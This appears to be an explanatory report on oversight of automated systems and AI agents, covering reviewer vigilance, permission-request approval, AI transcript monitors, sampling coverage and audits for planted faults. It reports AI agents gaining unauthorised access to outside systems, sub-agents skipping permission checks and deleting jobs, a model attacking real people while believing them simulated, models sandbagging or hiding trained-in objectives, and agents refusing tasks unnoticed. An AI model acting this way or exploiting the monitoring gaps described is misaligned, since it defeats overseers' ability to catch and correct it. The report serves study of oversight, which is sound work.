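| Test | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
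|---|---|---|
| Luggage-like images | 7% (half of images) | 30% (1 in 100) |
| Tool search, no corrections | 10% (half of images) | 31% (1 in 50) |
| Tool search, corrections allowed | 4% (half of images) | 10% (1 in 50) |
| Breast scans | 12% (half of scans) | 30% (routine screening) |
| Luggage game | 8% (over 1 in 100) | 73% (under 1 in 667) |

Missing a weapon in a game has no serious consequences, and players may also find unfamiliar items harder to recognise. Still, if the parcel reviewers in the earlier example found only 27 percent of faults, they would need about 110,000 checks instead of 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

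Rarity can also make the decline over time worse. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people did a monitoring task in blocks of just under two minutes. The miss rate fell from 29 to about 17 percent as people practised when each block had 16 targets, but rose from 40 to as much as 76 percent when each had two. With only two targets, the figure for any single block is unreliable, but the opposite trends are clear.

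Which remedy is likely to work depends on why reviewers miss faults. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If that holds for office work, a correction key would not help much, because a reviewer whose mind has wandered doesn't notice the fault at all.

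### Relying on automation that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known experiment on over-reliance in 1993. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main test, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with malfunctions on a set of gauges. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the system missed.

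For some people the system's reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group caught about a third of the malfunctions that the system missed, while the second group caught about four fifths.

The steady systems included some with low reliability, so steadiness seems to have mattered more than accuracy. This is slightly different from showing that people check less when automation is usually right. Over-reliance also depended on people having other work to do. When the gauges were their only task, they caught failures very well with either kind of automation.

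Neville Moray and other critics later objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with three tasks may sensibly check a reliable gauge only once a minute, and so miss a failure that lasts 20 seconds. The objection is good, but the failure still goes unnoticed. An employer who wants people to catch such failures has to give them fewer competing tasks.

### Alarm overload at Milford Haven

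Automation can also give people too many warnings. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid could not drain from a vessel and built up inside it. About five hours after the trouble began, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded. The control system was ordinary industrial automation, with no machine learning.

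Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each operator had spent 30 seconds on each alarm, together they could have dealt with 44. Most alarms were classed as high priority, so the important ones did not stand out. The displays also lacked an overview of the process, which could have shown that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

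In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published guidance on alarm rates. During normal running, an operator should receive at most about one alarm every ten minutes. After a major upset, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, while more than 100 is excessive. The rate at Milford Haven was 25 times the manageable level. Only about 5 percent of alarms should have the highest priority. These limits come from experience and surveys of control rooms rather than controlled experiments, so they work better as warning signs than as exact thresholds.

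Computer-security analysts have a similar problem. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* reports that they must investigate large numbers of alerts one at a time, and that most are false. The engineers at Optus received far fewer alerts but still dismissed two real ones during an upgrade, so a low alarm rate does not guarantee that anyone will investigate the alarms.

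### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI coding agents can also send people a stream of requests. Claude Code traditionally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97 percent in August. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a careful person would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

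Anthropic's experiment with planted faults is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Once in each session, the research company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The detection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. (An automatic AI check, a method covered in the next section, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.)

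The testers had no code of their own to lose, so ordinary users might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default. And testers who approve everything without reading may reach 50 requests sooner, which could explain some of the fall from 17 to 5 percent. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Tiredness is unlikely to explain this, and a habit of clicking "yes" to get on with the work seems more plausible.

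Many users also turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the harm outlasts a single session. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets in handling its failures. In their view, supervising AI agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. The position paper has no experiment of its own, but it cites studies that include programmers' accounts of losing concentration and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These studies give some reason for concern,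 but they don't measure whether reviewers find fewer faults after months of supervising agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, the agent learns to write smoother plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not as something anyone has observed in a deployed agent.

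Faas and colleagues followed tutors doing real review work for three months, but measured how the work felt rather than how many faults the tutors found. Tutors called the reading repetitive, and one eventually did not want to read any more. They were also unsure what counted as a fault. One tutor noticed that they had seen a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another.

In the ninth week the researchers changed the reviewing screen. Tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to read and to share interesting ones with each other. After the change, all but one gave higher ratings for mastery of the task, though all but one rated the work as sociable as before or less so. Because the study had only eight tutors and did not count missed faults, it cannot show whether more satisfying work leads to better detection.

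### What the remedies achieve and cost

Sending fewer alerts is the simplest remedy. In a study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that the chance of a clinician accepting a computer reminder fell by about 30 percent with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. The clinicians with the most reminders may also have had the most complicated patients, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole drop.

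Ranking alerts helps for the same reason that checking the riskier parcels first does. Suppose a team receives 400 alerts a day, four of them real, and has time to read 40. If a ranking puts three of the real alerts among those 40, real alerts make up 7.5 percent of what the team reads instead of 1 percent, but nobody reads the fourth real alert.

Airports plant faults to keep screeners alert. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Laboratory evidence supports combining planted targets with feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was a burst of images in which targets were common and people received feedback. According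 to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, such a burst leads people to expect more targets and stay readier to report one after targets become rare again.

The drawback of planting faults is that it causes more false alarms. Suppose that in the parcel company's sample of 30,000 routes, planted faults raise the detection rate from 50 to 70 percent and the false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 percent. The reviewers then find about two of the three real faults instead of one or two, but spend 50 hours re-examining the 300 extra false alarms. The extra work may be worthwhile for airport security but probably isn't for parcels.

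To make a tenth of the routes faulty, the company would have to add about 55 faulty routes to a daily pile of 500, giving reviewers 11 percent more to read. It would also have to ensure that no planted fault reaches a real parcel. The faults should vary, because players of the luggage game were best at spotting the items they saw often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted faults a break, different work or more training. They also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance.

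Short shifts reduce the decline in attention over time. Mackworth's half-hour breaks restored attention fully, but a company that gave everyone half an hour off after each half-hour of work would need twice as many reviewers. Klein and Feltmate describe a 30-second interruption every five minutes, which greatly reduced the decline and took up only about a tenth of the time. Neither schedule would help much with Claude Code's permission requests, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

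A second reader doubles the work. Two people who each miss 30 percent of faults would together miss only 9 percent if their misses were independent, but a fault that one person overlooks is often hard for the other to see too. The benefit also depends heavily on who reads second. When two people read the ordering assistant's conversations in the test described earlier, one flagged seven that the other did not, while the other flagged only one that the first did not.

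Experiments on second readers have had mixed results. Wolfe's group found no improvement when two people searched together, while *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which a second reader reduced misses. It also describes a benefit from giving each searcher different types of target, which may be a more efficient way to use two people. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases was no better than having two people read each scan. But a second reader cannot make up for very poor attention. If each person catches 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, it would take about 15 independent reviewers to match the automatic check's 89 percent.

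Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer can't influence it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people, in which designs that made people think for themselves, including one that asked for their decision first, reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. People disliked the most effective designs most. Judging first also takes longer. If a reviewer can approve a route in ten seconds but needs two minutes to plan one, the company gets a twelfth as many reviews for the same money.

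### Fewer requests at better moments

Gaube and colleagues treat effective oversight as a matter of design, including the overseer's tools, training, time and authority to act. The experiments largely support this view. Giving people a key to correct their answers cut misses of rare tools by about two thirds, and people who had only gauges to watch caught failures that busier people missed. Poor results from one way of reviewing therefore do not show that people are bad at reviewing in general.

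Claude Code's users also seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3 percent of permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been a matter of taste rather than danger, so the 39 percent is not a detection rate. But it suggests that people read the plans, and one plan can cover dozens of commands.

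However, an agent may depart from the plan, so some commands need their own check. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and all the dangerous ones are among the 4 percent that delete something or send data elsewhere. If the agent asks only about those 4 percent, the user sees 40 requests instead of 1,000, and one in 40 is dangerous. That is still rare enough to be a problem, since Fleck and Mitroff's searchers missed 31 percent of tools when tools appeared in one search in 50. Adding four harmless planted requests that look dangerous would raise the share the user should catch to about one in nine. At one in ten, the searchers missed 19 percent of tools.

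A short delay before an approved command runs would let the user withdraw a hasty "yes", much as the correction key did. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on people who supervise AI agents, and approving a command is quite different from looking for a hammer. But an agent's developer could test it fairly easily, using the same kind of planted command as Anthropic.

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even when its automatic check is running. To follow this advice, people must recognise in advance which changes are high-stakes. If a dangerous command falls among the 960 that the agent never asks about, even an attentive user has no chance to refuse it.

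## AI reviewers: monitoring agents and searching for planted faults

A second AI system can review the commands that an agent issues without asking a person. OpenAI and Anthropic both review their staff's coding agents this way, partly because there is too much for people to read. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's system reviews tens of millions of interactions. One person would need more than 80 working years to review ten million interactions at a minute each, and would probably still miss many of the rare faults.

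### How one AI system reads another's records

The reviewing model reads a *transcript*, the log of one session with an agent, along with instructions about what to look for. A full transcript contains the user's request, the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted, and each command it ran and its result. The reviewing model then returns a score or a verdict, and software sends the most suspicious transcripts to a second check or straight to a person.

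OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking as its reviewing model, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The model checks the agent's reasoning and tool use for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. People then examine the suspicious cases.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair code that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. The command looks ordinary by itself, since programmers often delete files. A reviewer that also sees the request can tell that the programmer wanted the code repaired. The agent's reasoning may show whether it misunderstood the request or was looking for an easy way to finish.

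Tarre writes that the review happens after a session ends, while the other article calls it real-time. If Tarre is right, the system cannot stop an agent during a harmful act, although it can help OpenAI prevent the next one. Other monitors, including the automatic check on Claude Code's commands described in the previous section, are meant to act before harm occurs.

### Coverage at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic said that automated monitoring covered "a large majority" of its staff's use of Claude Code, and that people audited a small subset. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the monitoring in more detail. The shares below come from a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

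| Internal records | Reviewing model and what it reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with long reasoning, from common agent tools | Opus 4.6, answer only | All |
| Answers with long reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, answer only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Opus 4.8, prompt and answer | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompt and answer | 0.2% |
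| Everything else | Opus 4.8, prompt and answer | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 transcripts a week to researchers. That number is a good guide to how much people have to read, but not to how many faults the agents commit, because it excludes transcripts that the two stages missed or never received.

The chance that the reviewer gets any part of an incident depends heavily on the sampling rate. If the software samples each request independently, the reviewer has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one request from a ten-request incident at the 25 percent rate. At the 0.2 percent rate, the chance is only 9.5 percent for an incident with 50 requests, and the one request that reaches the reviewer may look harmless by itself.

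In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from *misalignment*, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The reason was a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, all in traffic sampled at 0.2 percent, according to ai.rud.is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating, and that it raised the rating because it was less certain.

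Outsiders have had limited means of checking these accounts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. They could therefore assess Anthropic's reasoning but not check its count of flags. Guidehouse was in a similar position with Meta's totals. However, a METR employee tested the monitoring system itself for three weeks early in the year and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

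### A two-stage review with false alarms

Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a week, and 100 of them contain unauthorised conduct. A fast first reviewer reads every session, flagging 90 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flagging 1 percent of the sound ones. A slower reviewer then reads only the flagged sessions. It confirms 80 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the sound ones.

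| Stage | Faulty sessions | Sound sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first reviewer | 90 | 9,999 |
| Sent to people | 72 | 200 |

People receive 272 transcripts, about a quarter of them faulty. Reading them at ten minutes each takes 45 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for everything the first reviewer flagged. But the second stage misses another 18 real faults, so 28 of the 100 never reach a person.

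The figure of 2 percent may be too low, because the first reviewer has already wrongly flagged every sound session that reaches the second. If both stages use the same model, it may well make the same mistake twice. If the second stage's false-alarm rate were 20 percent, people would receive about 2,070 transcripts, only 72 of them faulty.

As with the parcels, estimating the misses takes less work with planted faults than with random checks. Someone would have to read about 107,000 of the remaining sessions, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one of the 28.

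The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built an AI reviewer to look for cheating by AI models in its tests, and evaluated it on real cases instead of planted ones. It revised the reviewer several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the reviewer missed by using examples that people had found by hand. This method takes little effort, but it favours cases that are easy to spot. If the reviewer finds 90 percent of obvious cheating and 20 percent of subtle cheating, and the two are equally common, its true detection rate is 55 percent. A test using only obvious examples would put the rate at 90 percent. AISI sensibly treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound.

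### Searching 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then carried out a very large two-stage review of its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it to the internet.

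That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed others in which Claude also had access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across these in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, all of which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

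Finding all four is encouraging but doesn't establish a high detection rate. A method that finds only 47 percent of such incidents would still find four out of four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. The first stage probably works well for this type of fault, since an agent that enters an outside system will almost always leave an address in the log. That stage would probably miss an agent that quietly did poor work inside Anthropic's own systems.

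The fourth incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Routine monitoring and the first special search both missed it, and staff came across it while preparing records for somebody else.

### What revealed other faults at Anthropic

In another case, the damage revealed the fault. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. ai.rud.is reports that the monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor these agents. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no transcript to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

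The longest known gap involved filters rather than an agent. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used Claude without the filters that block dangerous biological information. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped any record of what they would have flagged, so no reviewer could have noticed a suspicious pattern in the flags. During that time, about 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic later had another Claude model search the transcripts it still held. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

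Another delay was shorter. A news story on the trading site Webull describes Claude agents that refused parts of a task without their operators noticing until a manual review found the refusals three days later.

Some misuse can be detected only by examining many sessions together. Anthropic says it has caught several attacks on customers' systems only by looking at many requests together, and it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to do this more often. Data kept for only 30 days would have been deleted long before August, too early to find January's incident then, though that incident happened in a test, not in a customer's account.

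### Three searches for planted faults

Auditors can also look for faults by questioning a model, instead of waiting for one to appear in a log. To measure how well this works, researchers train a fault into a model and ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it.

In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, researchers trained a model to please the automatic graders used in AI training, even where the graders were wrong. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that did not need any, because it had learned that graders liked chocolate. Four teams had three days to discover this hidden objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. This suggests that access matters, but even if it did not, there would be a one-in-four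 chance that the only team to fail was the one with the least access.

The UK exercise was about *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the input contained a hidden password, and the other three were sound. The team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

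A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the five models. They could question the models and use *probes*, simple programs that check a model's internal numbers for signs of deception. They classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three models that weren't sandbagging, and said they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the probes also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough.

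The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Showing a sandbagging model a single correct answer was enough to restore its full performance. The team used this to identify Cedar as a sandbagger, and it also correctly judged one model sound. But it dropped its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger. In total, it classified two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if it had called them all sound.

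Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught the second sandbagger if it had had time to train that model on the right test. That is plausible, but they did this analysis after learning the answers. Their more useful finding is that sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But a developer can train every model this way before testing it, without knowing which ones are sandbagging.

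### AuditBench: 56 models and an AI investigator

Exercises with human teams are expensive, and a team can't repeat one once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour in copies of Meta's Llama model, such as flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on programming tests. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

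The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used another AI system to write many varied openings of text, had the model under test continue them, and gave the investigator the results. The method requires more control over the input than a normal chat window allows, but no access to the model's internals.

Tools that read or changed a model's internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. The same tools made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

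| Exercise | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Internals and training data | 3 of 3 teams found it |
| Hidden objective | Messages only | The one team failed |
| Sandbagging | Messages and internals | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sandbagging | The same, plus training | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| AuditBench | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs succeeded |
| AuditBench | Chat and the best text tool | 58.0% of runs succeeded |
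| AuditBench | Chat and tools for internals | About the same as ordinary chat, on average |

More evidence sometimes distracted the investigator. When one tool gave it transcripts from a program that stages test conversations, it recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the tool. But it recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it spent less time asking its own questions. Using two investigators with different tools might therefore work better than giving one investigator all the tools.

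Some faults appear only with certain users. One group of models gave nothing but praise to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so the investigator rarely noticed the fault in ordinary chat. It could find the fault with a tool that made the models write the user's side of a conversation, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

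Repeating a weak audit many times is a poor substitute for a better tool. Ordinary chat revealed one model's bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16. If that is the true rate, an auditor would need about 47 runs for a 95 percent chance that at least one names the bias. Those runs would also produce 470 guesses, nearly all of them wrong, and a real auditor would have no answer key to show which were right.

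AuditBench also can't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model, because every one of its models contains a planted fault. The UK exercise included sound models, and false alarms were the team's biggest problem.

### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that tools can detect, while a fault that develops during ordinary training might be more diffuse. The AuditBench investigator also knew there was a fault to find. An auditor who examines a new model before release doesn't know whether it has a hidden fault, and has to decide when to stop looking.

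Planted faults may also be harder to find than real ones. The UK team's colleagues were trying to defeat it, which imitates a dishonest developer fairly well but is probably too pessimistic a test for faults that arise by accident. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might write down its reasoning where a reviewer can read it, whereas these models had learned to underperform without such reasoning.

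AuditBench's results vary too much for any single rate to be taken too seriously. Average success across the tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest, even though the two groups had the same 14 faults and differed only in training method. Nobody knows which method produces faults most like natural ones. The UK exercise can't provide a detection rate either, because it had only one team and ten models, including five from a practice round.

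### Blind spots that reviewer and reviewed may share

An AI reviewer can share blind spots with the agent whose work it reads. For example, if the two are related models that learned from the same data that a risky shortcut is normal, the reviewer may not flag the shortcut when the agent takes it.

AuditBench provides little evidence on how well Claude models review other Claude models, because it used a Claude model to investigate Llama models. Anthropic's own monitoring mostly has Claude models read other Claude models' work. In February, Anthropic said it trusted its AI evaluators mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, and partly because the models had behaved as expected in real use. Fifty hours of review at one verdict every five minutes would cover 600 verdicts. If reviewers found no faults in those 600, the rule of three would still allow a fault rate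 as high as 0.5 percent, and even that limit would hold only if the reviewers could recognise a subtly wrong verdict.

For the August report, Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models whose risk the report assesses, to review the assessment. According to The Next Web, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code. This gave it far more evidence than METR's staff had, but a model with a hidden fault would be a poor judge of whether it has one. The two reviews have different weaknesses, so they are more useful together than either is alone.

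Developers can reduce the problem by having several models, including older ones and ones from other companies, read the same transcripts, and having people review the ones the models disagree about. This won't find mistakes that all the models share, so people still need to read some transcripts that every model passed.

### Models that suspect a test

Planted faults and staged tests become less informative if the model recognises them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment. A model can consider this without acting differently. Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour by using tools that read the model's internals. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,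 2026), suspicion of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how far, or in which direction, suspicion changes the model's behaviour. This could matter a lot. Suppose a test finds bad conduct in 1 percent of transcripts. If suspicion prevented all bad conduct in 43 percent of the transcripts, the rate in the rest would be about 1.75 percent, which is worse but not alarming. If it did so in 96 percent, the rate in the rest would be 25 percent. Anthropic's August assessment lists as a limitation that such suspicion may be more common than the company believes.

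Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

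They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model believed that nothing was real. That seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. An agent's statement that its targets are simulated sounds like an innocent explanation, so a model reviewing the transcript should check it against independent evidence, such as a list of the computers that belong to the test.

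Reading transcripts of ordinary work avoids part of the problem, because nobody has staged anything for the agent to recognise. If software picks sessions at random after they end, the agent also can't know which ones a reviewer will read. But reviewers depend on what the agent writes down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

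Developers can compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real work. Anthropic argued in February that its earlier models showed no major differences between the two, based on its monitoring and user reports. This is a good argument if the monitoring is thorough. If monitoring covers only 0.2 percent of traffic, it checks 2,000 of every million requests, and even if all 2,000 were clean, as many as 1,500 of the million could be faulty.
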